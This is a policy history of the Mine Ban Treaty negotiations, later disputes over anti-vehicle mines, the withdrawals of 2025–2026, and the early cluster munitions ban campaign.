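The amended protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected to the word "primarily". In a statement during the talks, it argued that the definition should differ from that of any other mine only in making clear that the intended victim is a person. Its lawyers feared that a government could claim some other primary purpose for what was plainly an anti-personnel mine. Goose gave the example of Britain, which he said had reclassified one of its anti-personnel mines as "a runway denial mine" before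 it supported the ban.

Germany tried to limit the word's effect by reading out a statement of its meaning on behalf of itself and 19 other states, including the United States, Britain and France. The statement, which the United Nations recorded, said the word was there only to make clear that an anti-vehicle mine did not become an anti-personnel mine by having an anti-handling device. The Red Cross delegate welcomed this but said it left a humanitarian problem unsolved. Anti-tank mines scattered from a distance and fitted with such devices would be just as dangerous to civilians as anti-personnel mines, and would usually kill their victims.

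The Pentagon had a more serious reason for keeping the word "primarily" in the definition than the campaign tended to acknowledge. Its officials told reporters in July 1997 that they had studied a definition without the word, expecting it to cover four or five types of landmine. They said it covered 35 weapon systems, some of which had nothing to do with mines. The list was secret, so outsiders could not check whether the Pentagon's reading of the definition was reasonable.

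### A conference for supporters

On the day the Geneva conference closed, Canada announced a meeting for states that wanted a ban. At the end of that meeting, held in Ottawa in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return within 14 months to sign a treaty. Most of the delegates had not known he would do this. About 50 governments publicly supported a worldwide ban at the time, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), who followed the talks as members of the Red Cross delegation.

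The table combines their figures with those of Williams, who wrote the foreword to the UNODA volume, and those in Velin's (1997) report from the Oslo talks, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*.

| Date and place | What the figure counts | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | Declared supporters of a ban | 14 |
| May 1996, Geneva | Declared supporters of a total ban | more than 40 |
| October 1996, Ottawa | Full participants in Canada's conference | 50 |
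| June 1997, Brussels | Signatures on a declaration for a comprehensive ban | 97 |
| September 1997, Oslo | Full participants in the negotiation | 90 |
| December 1997, Ottawa | Signatures on the treaty | 122 |

States supported a ban in principle much more readily than they committed to one. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue a ban by 155 votes to none, with ten abstentions, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*. The United States had proposed the resolution. Six months later, about 155 states attended the Brussels conference, but more than 50 left without signing its declaration.

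At least 32 of the 122 signatories had not been full participants in the Oslo negotiations. This is limited evidence of momentum, because many of them gave up little by signing. The Arms Control Association noted that nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no significant mine problem. Some badly mined countries, including Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, did plan to sign.

Canada let governments choose their own status at the 1996 meeting. Any that shared the aim could take part, and the rest could observe. For the Oslo conference, Norway formally limited participation and voting to states that had endorsed the Brussels declaration. Everyone else was an observer. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide.

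These two rules reversed how bargaining had worked in the CCW. In Geneva, a government that wanted a weaker text could wait for the others to lower their demands. In Oslo, it had to endorse a comprehensive ban before it could propose an exception, and then win the support of two-thirds of the participants. If all 90 voted, 31 could block the change. African states made up about a third of the participants, and Velin reports that they stayed united against any concession to the United States.

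Even with these rules, the ban's supporters disagreed. Velin's *Verification Issue Cleaves Landmine Ban Supporters* describes a split in the spring of 1997 between states that wanted a short text without formal verification and states that wanted to move the talks to the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference, another Geneva body that worked by consensus, included all the large mine producers and had not agreed on an agenda for the year.

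The rules also had a drawback. Russia, an observer in Oslo, complained in its closing statement that the text ignored the legitimate interests of states that had not fully participated. Russia was partly responsible for its own limited role, since it could have endorsed the declaration. But when a conference admits only supporters, its participants hear less about why other states refuse, and those states have an easy reason to reject the result.

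### The American package in Oslo

The United States announced on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the conference opened, that it would participate fully. The conference is harder to reconstruct than a UN meeting. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) notes that the official proceedings were still not public the following June, and the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote. He and his deputies judged which position had majority support. The best evidence is Maslen and Herby's article, which cites the numbered proposals, together with Velin's reporting.

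#### Korea

On the first day, the American delegation proposed an exception for activities supporting a United Nations command wherever one had concluded an armistice. Only Korea met this description, though the proposal did not name it. Delegates discussed the exception at length, inside and outside the hall, and decided they could not accept it. The United States then dropped the geographic exception and sought a delay to protect its mines in Korea.

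#### Mixed anti-tank systems

Some American weapons scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so that the anti-personnel mines would keep soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. The American delegation first asked for an exception for anti-personnel mines in these systems. It also tried to widen the draft's definition of an anti-handling device from a device attached to a mine or placed under it to include one placed "near" it. This would have exempted three American systems by counting their anti-personnel mines as anti-handling devices. One negotiator compared the idea to painting the word "dog" on a cow, and other delegates asked what "near" meant.

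#### Delay

The American request to defer certain obligations for nine years came closer to success than any other part of the package. Japan also wanted states to be able to defer, and the conference considered a general transition period that any government could use. Maslen and Herby write that the conference dropped the idea after the United States judged that the provision, as it stood, would not be enough to ensure early American membership. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, had telephoned President Clinton late at night to suggest keeping only a long deferral and giving up the rest of the package. The campaign and the firmest pro-ban governments denounced the call.

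#### Withdrawal

The United States wanted to be able to leave the treaty if attacked. A draft from earlier in the year would have let states withdraw on a year's notice, but not during a war. Some governments opposed any right to withdraw, because states at war were the most likely to use it. The final text shortened the notice to six months but kept the wartime restriction, so the United States did not get the exit it wanted.

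#### Verification

The United States also asked for stronger measures to check compliance, and other governments wanted similar measures. Germany wanted real inspection, while Mexico at first wanted none. Under the compromise, members must report each year on their stockpiles and minefields, and a majority of members can send a fact-finding mission to a country under suspicion. The Institute for Policy Studies counts five American amendments, all rejected, and says all of them would have weakened the treaty, but that description hardly fits a request for better verification. The Red Cross had urged governments not to let verification delay the ban, so the pro-ban side had chosen to accept weaker checks in return for an absolute rule.

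#### Who would have conceded

Velin says Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands. Canada was also looking for a compromise, and English reports that campaigners booed Axworthy as he entered the conference hall because they had heard he was trying to weaken the text. Opposition to the American demands came mainly from heavily mined countries. Delegates also reasoned that Russia and China would stay out regardless, so a concession would gain one signature at most. The United States withdrew on the last working day, and Velin says it knew it would lose a vote.

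The contents of the package also mattered. English thinks Canada and the campaign might have tolerated mines attached to anti-tank mines, but not separate ones laid around them. The conference discussed a transition period at length, so a government that had asked only for time might have won a concession.

### How the refusal of exceptions worked

In Brussels, Williams had said the campaign wanted a treaty "without exceptions, reservations or loopholes", and that no government deserved a concession that undermined it. The conference rejected the American proposal for an exception in Korea and another, evidently from Venezuela, that would have permitted mines when national security was in exceptional danger. Most participants thought a national-security clause would undermine the whole treaty, since almost every government that lays mines believes its security is in danger.

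Reservations would have let each government write its own exception when it joined the treaty. The first Austrian draft, from late 1996, prohibited them. In Oslo, several states tried and failed to add a wartime exception or delete the article banning them. When the campaign spoke of loopholes, it mostly meant the word "primarily", which Austria had removed in its second draft, in March 1997.

The campaign had no vote in Oslo, but it had members on government delegations, including those of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands, and it could embarrass a government at home in a way the Red Cross could not. Its refusal was probably most useful to states that already wanted a treaty without exceptions. It made compromise riskier for Canada, which had the closest ties to Washington and the most to lose if the campaigners turned against it.

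The refusal to allow exceptions was less absolute than the slogan suggested. The treaty lets members keep mines for training deminers, and the campaign objected unsuccessfully to the lack of a firm limit on how many. The treaty also gives governments more time than Austria's first draft, which proposed one year for destroying stockpiles and five for clearing minefields, each with a possible extension. The conference settled on four years for stockpiles and ten for minefields, with extensions only for clearance. These changes made the treaty easier to join without allowing anyone to lay mines, which may be why the campaign accepted them.

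### The American case

President Clinton set out the argument on 17 September, the day he refused to sign the treaty. About 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, only 27 miles from Seoul. Mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived. They lay along a demilitarised zone with no villages or civilians, so in his view they were not part of the problem the treaty addressed. He promised to stop using anti-personnel mines everywhere else by 2003 and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006.

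His complaint about the anti-tank systems is harder to dismiss than the negotiator's joke suggests. The treaty expressly permitted other countries' anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices. American designers instead protected theirs with separate small mines, and Clinton said the anti-tank systems destroyed or deactivated themselves when the battle was over. A short-lived American mine could plausibly do less harm over its lifetime than a permanent anti-vehicle mine with a sensitive device, yet the treaty banned only the American one. There was still a reason to distinguish them, since a device attached to a mine endangers a person who disturbs that mine, while a separate mine endangers anyone who walks past.

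American officials also argued that a treaty without the main producers would not affect the source of the mines, and that the Conference on Disarmament could include those producers. The main producers were indeed missing from Oslo, but the Conference had so far only appointed a coordinator to hold consultations about possible talks.

Fifteen retired American officers, including former commanders in Korea, had disputed the military need for anti-personnel mines in an open letter of April 1996, calling them "not essential". In May 1998 Washington indicated that it should be able to sign by 2006, but by 2019 it had still not joined. Supporters of the package could reply that a binding transition period would have held the United States to its date, but the United States might equally have withdrawn when the period ran out.

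### The wording of the ban

Article 2 covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and capable of injuring, incapacitating or killing someone. The wording omits "primarily", so a government can no longer escape the rule by naming a second purpose. The definition still depends on how a device was designed, but delegates in Oslo agreed, on Australia's initiative, that the treaty also prohibits explosives improvised or adapted to work as anti-personnel mines.

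The deletion of "primarily" came with a concession. Under the next sentence of the definition, an anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device does not count as an anti-personnel mine "as a result of being so equipped". Austria took this wording from Germany's 1996 statement about "primarily" and inserted it in the same draft that removed the word. The change replaced a vague term that might have excluded almost anything with an explicit exclusion for one class of weapon. In Oslo, Norway proposed wording to clarify the exclusion, but the conference did not adopt it.

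Under the sentence's last few words, an anti-handling device alone does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine, but a mine that a person can set off in some other way may still be banned. By definition, the device must also activate when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. Britain proposed the words "or otherwise intentionally disturb", and several delegations took them to mean that a mechanism sensitive enough to explode at an innocent touch is not an anti-handling device. On that reading, the ban would cover a mine with such a mechanism. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* explains that the campaign has defended this reading ever since, though some governments later disputed it.

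### Did the narrow object make the strong rule possible?

Limiting the ban to anti-personnel mines probably helped. Most of the 20 governments behind the 1996 statement, which had taken care to exempt anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, went on to sign the treaty. This is consistent with Wurst's remark that many governments would have left if the ban had covered anti-tank mines. However, no one tested this by proposing a wider ban and seeing how many governments left.

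A narrow scope was not enough by itself. The 1996 protocol covered almost the same weapons but was much weaker, and governments had agreed to it only sixteen months before the treaty. The biggest change was in who could take part and how many of them could block a decision.

The most familiar rival explanation is the visibility of the victims. Photographs of Diana, Princess of Wales, in an Angolan minefield in January 1997 were published worldwide, and she died the day before the Oslo conference opened. English credits her death with moving Britain dramatically towards the treaty. But in May the new Labour government had already suspended the use of anti-personnel mines and promised to destroy its stocks. Survivors had also addressed the Geneva conference in 1996, and the text did not improve. The suffering explains why so many governments wanted a ban better than why they got one in Oslo.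 Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, puts more weight on how campaigners used such evidence, arguing that they moved decisions about the use of force out of the closed world of commanders and arms control diplomats and into public debate.

It is hard to tell how much of the campaign's success came from its narrow demand and how much from the low military value of anti-personnel mines. A Red Cross study that 55 former military personnel from 19 countries endorsed in 1996 found the usefulness of these mines questionable, while anti-tank mines drew no comparable criticism. Leaving out anti-tank mines may have helped partly because the campaign then asked armies to give up only the weapon they could most easily spare. Anti-personnel mines were also more valuable on some borders than on others. Finland, South Korea and Pakistan thought they still needed theirs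 and stayed out of the treaty. The producers that refused to join probably also saw some military use for the mines.

Middle-sized states organized the negotiations. Canada issued the invitation, Austria wrote the drafts, and Belgium and Norway hosted the decisive meetings. All four had taken part in the CCW talks without getting a ban, so their leadership mattered most once they abandoned the consensus rule. Some of them were still ready to bargain with Washington in the final week, but the African states, many with mines in their own fields, were numerous enough to keep an exception from passing.

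## Landmines: what the definition left out, and the withdrawals of 2025–2026

Within two years of the Oslo conference, the governments that had agreed on the Mine Ban Treaty were divided over whether it banned anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident. The campaign classifies mines by their effect, so it counts any mine that explodes from an innocent act as an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker intended. France and Germany classified mines by their design and held that the treaty did not cover those built for vehicles, even if a person could trigger them.

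### One mine, two readings

Some anti-vehicle mines have a tilt rod, a thin pole that stands up from the mine. A tank passing over it pushes the pole aside, and the mine explodes under the hull. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) gives the trigger forces for the American M-15, which five treaty members reportedly stocked. Its pressure fuse needs at least 158 kg, more than almost anyone weighs, but its tilt rod needs only 1.7 kg, which a farmer walking through tall grass could easily exert.

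With the pressure fuse alone, the M-15 is lawful on either reading. With the rod, its legality depends on what it means for a mine to be "designed" for a person to set off. On the design reading, the mine is not anti-personnel, even if a person walks into the rod and sets it off, because the engineers put the rod there for a vehicle to hit.

On the effect reading, a fuse triggered by 1.7 kg is triggered by a person's contact, as its designers knew. The exclusion for anti-handling devices doesn't exempt the mine, because the rod is its main fuse and not a device to protect it. Calling the rod an anti-handling device would also conflict with the word "intentionally" in the treaty's definition of such devices, since the farmer didn't disturb the mine on purpose. In a fact sheet on the Landmine Monitor website, Human Rights Watch concluded that tilt rods, tripwires, breakwires and contact wires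 all appeared to be prohibited. It was less sure about magnetic and seismic sensors.

The word "designed" favours France and Germany more than the campaign tends to admit, since the negotiators could have written "capable of being exploded". But relying on design also reopens much of the loophole they closed by deleting "primarily", because a government can again exempt a mine just by naming a vehicle as its intended target.

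The campaign's best evidence is a record of the Oslo talks, published by Human Rights Watch and written by Stephen Goose, deputy head of the campaign's delegation. By his account, Britain's amendment originally read "or otherwise disturb", and Norway added "intentionally". Canada, Belgium, Chile and the African states supported Norway, arguing that the word would establish that a mine set off by an innocent act was banned. Britain accepted it the next day. On 8 September, Australia asked the full conference to recognise a consensus that anti-vehicle mines functioning as anti-personnel mines were prohibited, and nobody objected.

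Goose was a participant with a strong interest in the outcome, and a delegate may stay silent late in a negotiation without agreeing. But his account includes one exchange that is awkward for the design reading. When the United States complained that its mixed systems were safer than the anti-vehicle mines the draft allowed, Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not allow mines that exploded from an innocent act. If France and Germany were right about the text, that reply was wrong and the American complaint was largely justified.

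### Who chose which reading

Kumagai (2009), in *When Humanitarianism Dictates Disarmament Policy*, compared 26 developed democracies as of 2002 and found that their military stake in anti-vehicle mines strongly influenced which definition they adopted. She then looked closely at Austria and Canada, which interpreted the treaty according to a mine's effect, and at France and Germany. Between 1998 and 2002, technical arguments about how reliably the mines worked had little influence on governments, partly because campaigners lacked the military information to press those arguments.

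From 2003 to 2005, German campaigners had more success by stressing the harm to civilians, and Germany moved to the effect reading. Kumagai is cautious about crediting the campaign for this change, because German industry could produce more advanced anti-vehicle mines and the army may have lost little by giving up the sensitive ones.

A government that accepted the effect reading could still keep a mine, because each government judged its own stock. Austria confirmed that its Pz 88 had an anti-handling device but said an unintentional act would not set it off. Belgium said the same of the HPD F2. France, which also held the HPD F2, argued that because the mine was buried, anyone removing it must be acting deliberately. Human Rights Watch complained that members offered no technical detail to support such claims.

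An agreed test might have settled the matter, but specialists who met at the Red Cross in 2001 couldn't find one for anti-handling devices. They had trouble measuring the difference between the force of a deliberate attempt to disarm a mine and the force of an accidental knock. A test for tilt rods looks easier, since Human Rights Watch listed trigger forces from 1.5 to 21 kg and a rule could at least have excluded the lowest. Some members acted without a common test. Slovakia destroyed its stock of one type of anti-vehicle mine with anti-lift mechanisms, and Belgium banned certain firing devices as booby traps.

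### The attempt to regulate anti-vehicle mines separately

In December 2001 the members of the CCW asked a group of experts to consider what diplomats called "mines other than anti-personnel mines". The United States and Denmark led a proposal, later backed by about 30 states, that borrowed from the 1996 rules on anti-personnel mines. It would have required anti-vehicle mines to be detectable, and those scattered from a distance to destroy or deactivate themselves, but it would not have banned them. The proposal suited the United States, which already had mines that destroyed themselves.

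Russia, China and Pakistan were among the states that resisted binding requirements on detectability and active life. Because a protocol required consensus, their opposition was enough to block it, and the talks ended without one at the review conference of November 2006. Instead, 25 states, including the United States, declared that they would follow similar limits as national policy. Even if adopted, the proposal would not have settled the dispute over tilt rods, because a detectable mine that destroys itself after a month could still kill someone who brushes against it in the first week.

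The number of casualties such a protocol might have prevented is hard to estimate. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024. Improvised mines accounted for 2,077 of them and factory-made anti-personnel mines for 1,540. The remaining 2,662 must cover factory-made anti-vehicle mines, unexploded shells, cluster submunitions and all unidentified devices. These anti-vehicle mines therefore caused at most about two-fifths of the recorded casualties, and probably far fewer. But casualty counts don't measure all the harm, since a single suspected mine can close a road to food and medical supplies.

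Most of the evidence suggests that leaving these mines out in 1997 reflected existing resistance to regulating them, rather than making them harder to regulate later. In their 1996 statement, a year before Oslo, twenty governments had taken care to exempt anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices. The main opponents in 2006 had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so its exclusions did not change their legal obligations. They had also resisted strict rules on anti-personnel mines in 1996.

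The exclusion may still have done some damage among the treaty's own members. Governments that wanted to keep sensitive mines could cite its wording. Once the public believed that landmines had been banned, campaigners would have found it harder to raise the same alarm about the ones that remained. The obvious way around the CCW was another stand-alone treaty, but many of the states that would have had to lead it owned anti-vehicle mines and wanted to keep them, as they had in 1997.

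### What the ban achieved

The clearest gain is the destruction of stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Landmine Monitor. Greece and Ukraine were the only members known to still hold stocks after missing their deadlines. Another 62 countries kept some mines for training and research, including Finland, which had more than 12,000.

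Clearance has been slower. In 2014 members set a goal of clearing all mined land by 2025, but Landmine Monitor counts only five that have finished since then. Of the 32 members with current deadlines, 26 have been at work for 20 years or more. Clearance teams destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, one of the main demining charities.

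Few countries still produce anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor lists twelve that make them or reserve the right to, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active producers. The decline in trade is harder to credit to the treaty, because the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the Oslo negotiations. It kept to that policy until it announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024. Iran has recently advertised mines for export.

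Some states outside the treaty have never changed their conduct. Myanmar's army has used anti-personnel mines every year since the Monitor began reporting in 1999. Only the governments of Myanmar, North Korea and Syria used them in the year to October 2016. Russia has since laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine, and its forces have posted pictures of at least four types delivered by drone, according to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). Iran has also reportedly used them along its borders.

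#### Casualties

In the mid-1990s, the State Department estimated that mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year. Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 casualties for 2025. Harm has very likely fallen a great deal, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is an estimate of all casualties and the second includes only recorded ones.

Casualties rose 10% from 2024 to their highest total since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the casualties to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. That explanation fits some countries better than others. Syria's count rose from 1,015 to 1,602, an increase equal to about nine-tenths of the worldwide rise. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes Syria's increase to civilians returning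 home after the fall of the Assad government. Explosives already in the ground presumably caused most of those casualties. Myanmar's count fell from 2,029 to 1,891 but was still the highest of any country.

The increase was also almost entirely in injuries. Recorded deaths were 1,945 in 2024 and, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), 1,955 in 2025.

Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, which is more worrying for the treaty. Improvised mines still hurt more people, but the treaty covers them too, as the ICRC has pointed out. Armed groups make and lay many of these improvised mines, but only states can join the treaty.

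### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced the same intention two weeks later, but said the country faced no immediate military threat. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) is the source for the dates and production plans in the table.

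| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Said it would produce mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | no |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | no |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | yes |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | yes |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | yes |

No state had ever left the landmine treaty before. Of the five that withdrew, only Lithuania had already left another weapons ban, the cluster munitions treaty, that March. After the five withdrew and Lebanon joined, the landmine treaty's membership fell from 166 to 162, the figure in Al Jazeera's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026). In October 2026, Al Jazeera reported that Finland was seeking a million landmines.

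The military case for withdrawal was less settled than the ministers suggested. Latvia's armed forces had reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving. Their commander said that mines were not effective against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields around the clock would take too many people. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish army had written in 2022 that it did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. Finland carried out a new review in early 2025, but the government did not publish it.

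The treaty's ban on leaving in wartime may explain some of the timing. A government that thinks it might want mines in a future war has to leave while it is at peace, so leaving early is reasonable even if it faces no immediate threat.

Four ministers acted together and a fifth government soon followed, which looks like the ten-state illustration in reverse, with each departure making the next one easier. No other government has followed so far. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and was among at least 22 members that expressed concern about the withdrawals. ICBL-CMC nonetheless called the public reaction of other members "relatively muted", and Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged governments to condemn the departures loudly.

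### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine relied on the general law of treaties, which sometimes releases a state after a "fundamental change of circumstances". It argued that it had joined the treaty trusting in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it.

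ICBL-CMC has a strong argument against Ukraine's position. The treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and forbids withdrawal in wartime, so its negotiators plainly expected it to bind states under attack. ICBL-CMC also makes a weaker objection, that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out Ukraine's position during armed conflict. That article provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities.

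Ukraine's compliance had been in doubt long before. It missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile in 2010, and since 2022 there have been growing signs that its forces use anti-personnel mines, although the scale is unclear. Ukraine still counts as one of the 162 members.

### Would exceptions have kept them in?

Defenders of exceptions can now point to six countries. Under a treaty that forbids every use of a weapon, a frightened government can only comply fully, break the rule or leave. If the Oslo conference had accepted something like the American proposal for Korea, Finland might have mined a stretch of its border under supervision and remained bound everywhere else. Now that it has left the treaty, it is free to produce, stockpile and export mines.

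The five states that withdrew are still bound by the 1996 CCW protocol, a compromise the campaign opposed, which sets conditions on how armies lay anti-personnel mines. The loss is therefore smaller than the withdrawals suggest.

One argument against exceptions is that a wartime clause would have given every cautious army a reason to keep a stockpile ready for emergencies, and perhaps a factory as well. Many of the 55 million mines that were destroyed might still exist. Members fighting insurgencies could also have invoked a national security clause without the notice, parliamentary debate and foreign criticism that come with withdrawal. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, adds that contaminated land can take decades to clear. This is a reason to worry about lawful emergency use as much as about withdrawal.

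Nobody can observe what a looser treaty would have done, and the six states would not all have needed the same exception. A clause that let a state suspend the treaty after an invasion would have suited Ukraine, and few governments could have abused it. But it would not have helped the other five, which were at peace and would have needed permission to hold mines in case they were attacked. Almost any country that distrusts a neighbour could have asked for the same permission.

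## Cluster munitions: from a moratorium to a ban with exclusions

The treaty on cluster munitions contains the kind of written exceptions that the landmine campaign refused in Oslo. It leaves a small class of weapons outside the ban, and it lets members fight alongside allies that still use the banned ones. Yet the campaigners behind it widened their demand, from a halt in 2003 on using cluster munitions until the problems they caused were dealt with, to a ban by 2007.

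### A demand that left the main question open

The Cluster Munition Coalition, formed in November 2003, called for no use, production or trade of the weapons "until their humanitarian problems have been resolved". Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, follows the arguments inside the coalition over what this meant. Borrie attended the later talks as a researcher for the UN's disarmament institute and had unusually good access to the treaty's supporters. Norway, which started the talks, paid for an earlier history he wrote. He relies heavily on leaked diplomatic cables for his account of American motives.

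Cluster munitions harm civilians in two ways. During an attack, they spread explosions over a wide area that may contain civilians as well as soldiers. Afterwards, unexploded submunitions remain in fields and gardens, much like landmines. A more reliable fuse might solve the second problem but could not solve the first. The coalition's members had not agreed on which problem they wanted to solve, so they had not agreed on whether a moratorium could ever end.

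Some of the coalition's leaders found this vagueness useful in talks with reluctant governments. Thomas Nash, who was gradually becoming its coordinator, thought it made recruiting harder because nobody could tell what the coalition stood for. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada wanted to target the "worst culprits", and the coalition set up a technical group to list them. In November 2004 Rae McGrath, a veteran of the landmine campaign, told CCW delegates that even a cluster munition that almost never failed would be indiscriminate. Nash agreed, writing that as long as campaigners talked only about duds, governments could keep promising better bombs. The steering committee kept the 2003 wording anyway, at a time when hardly any government would consider a ban.

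The committee changed the wording twice in early 2007. In January, several members wanted to demand a ban outright, while Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to target "inaccurate and unreliable" weapons, which they expected more states to accept. They compromised by asking for a prohibition on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, though according to the minutes nobody present liked this wording much.

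A month later, 46 governments adopted a goal worded almost the same as the coalition's. The coalition now had to ask for more or demand only what the governments it was lobbying had already endorsed. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch argued against asking for more, because the coalition would seem to change its demand as soon as states had met it. After about five weeks of argument, the committee agreed to call for a treaty "banning cluster munitions by 2008" and to describe this as an update rather than a new call.

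| Date | What the coalition asked for | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | No use, production or trade until the humanitarian problems are resolved | Which problems, and whether better fuses could solve them |
| January 2007 | A prohibition on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians | Which weapons those were |
| Spring 2007 | A treaty banning cluster munitions by 2008 | How the treaty would define them |
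| May 2008 | "No exceptions, no delays and no loopholes" | What the coalition would accept if it could not get this |

Many ordinary member groups had thought the coalition already wanted a ban, so it lost little support by changing its demand. Borrie adds that the change made the governments' goal look like the middle ground. That is plausible, but he offers no way to test it, and the experiments on radical flanks found no such benefit from a larger demand alone.

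### What made a wider demand possible

Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. That November, the CCW's members met for their five-yearly review, which the coalition had spent months presenting as decisive. They could not agree to negotiate any restriction on the weapon. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, immediately announced a conference in Oslo. His government had taken office a year earlier promising to work for a ban, and the war gave it the opportunity it had been looking for.

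The war also produced the most damaging evidence against keeping modern cluster munitions. Britain and several other governments said self-destructing submunitions could solve the problem of duds. In 2005 Britain had promised that by 2015 all its submunitions would have a self-destruct mechanism and a failure rate below 1%. The M85, an Israeli design that Britain also held, was supposed to be one of these safer weapons.

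In December 2007 Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defence research establishment and Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal expert, published a study of M85 submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism. It combined a survey of what Israeli M85s had left on the ground in Lebanon with Norwegian tests on nearly identical submunitions. About 10% had failed. At that rate, a shell that scatters 63 submunitions leaves about six duds, compared with roughly two for every three shells at a 1% failure rate.

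The study covered one type of submunition, the M85, and one war. It was hard to dismiss because governments had held up the M85 as an example of what good engineering could do, and one of the armies that owned it had helped show otherwise. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain went on defending mechanical self-destruction for some months, but few other delegations listened.

Other evidence was rougher. Handicap International gathered records of 13,306 casualties worldwide and found that almost 98% were civilians. Armies may not report their own casualties to charities, so the true civilian share could be lower. The group thought the real total was at least 55,000, and perhaps 100,000, which is far below the likely toll from landmines. Campaigners therefore stressed the proportion of civilians among the victims more than the number of victims.

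National bans showed other governments that a general rule was possible but would be hard to write. Handicap International had called for a worldwide ban in February 2005, well before the coalition did. That April a Belgian senator, Philippe Mahoux, introduced a bill against *bombes à fragmentation*, a poor translation of "cluster bombs" that could cover many other weapons. Belgium passed the first national ban in early 2006, after the wording had caused considerable trouble with arms manufacturers. Austria's parliament passed its own ban in December 2007, the same week Vienna hosted a round of the treaty talks.

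### A phrase that most governments could sign

At the Oslo conference in February 2007, Norway asked governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause such harm, which implied that others did not. British officials noticed that the draft declaration left out "those", so the phrase could now mean some cluster munitions or all of them.

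Norway refused to settle the point, so governments with stockpiles could sign believing that their own weapons were acceptable, while those without any could believe they were backing a total ban. A New Zealand diplomat later told Borrie that the phrase was circular and so impossible to argue against in principle, since nobody could defend harm that was by definition unacceptable. Of the 49 governments present, only Japan, Poland and Romania declined to join.

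The ambiguity postponed the dispute over scope until France, Germany and Britain had promised a treaty by a set date. They then argued within the treaty negotiations about which weapons to keep.

### Everything in, unless a state could argue it out

Diplomats had usually discussed cluster munitions by separating acceptable types from unacceptable ones. Under that approach, a weapon stays legal until someone proves it unacceptable, and the armies that might have found the proof had seldom looked for it. Brian Rappert, an academic who worked with the coalition, searched years of British official papers for his 2005 report *Out of Balance*. He found that the government had made no practical assessment of how its cluster munitions affected civilians, while assuring parliament that it had balanced military need against humanitarian risk.

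Rappert, Nash and Richard Moyes, of the British group Landmine Action, wanted to shift the burden of proof to the weapons' owners. The treaty would define cluster munitions broadly and ban everything that fitted the definition. Governments would then have to justify each exclusion they wanted. This would ban weapons whose behaviour in the field was unknown, which the old approach had left legal.

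In October 2007 Nash emailed this argument to the small group of governments steering the talks. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition, came to accept it, partly because it gave him an orderly way to run a discussion. The draft for the Vienna conference that December defined a cluster munition as any munition that releases explosive submunitions, followed by the words "It does not mean the following" and three blank lines. Governments that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the conference to list it there as an exclusion.

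By the end of the Vienna meeting, two of the three paragraphs for exclusions covered harmless items such as smoke and flares, which left only paragraph (c) for weapons that explode.

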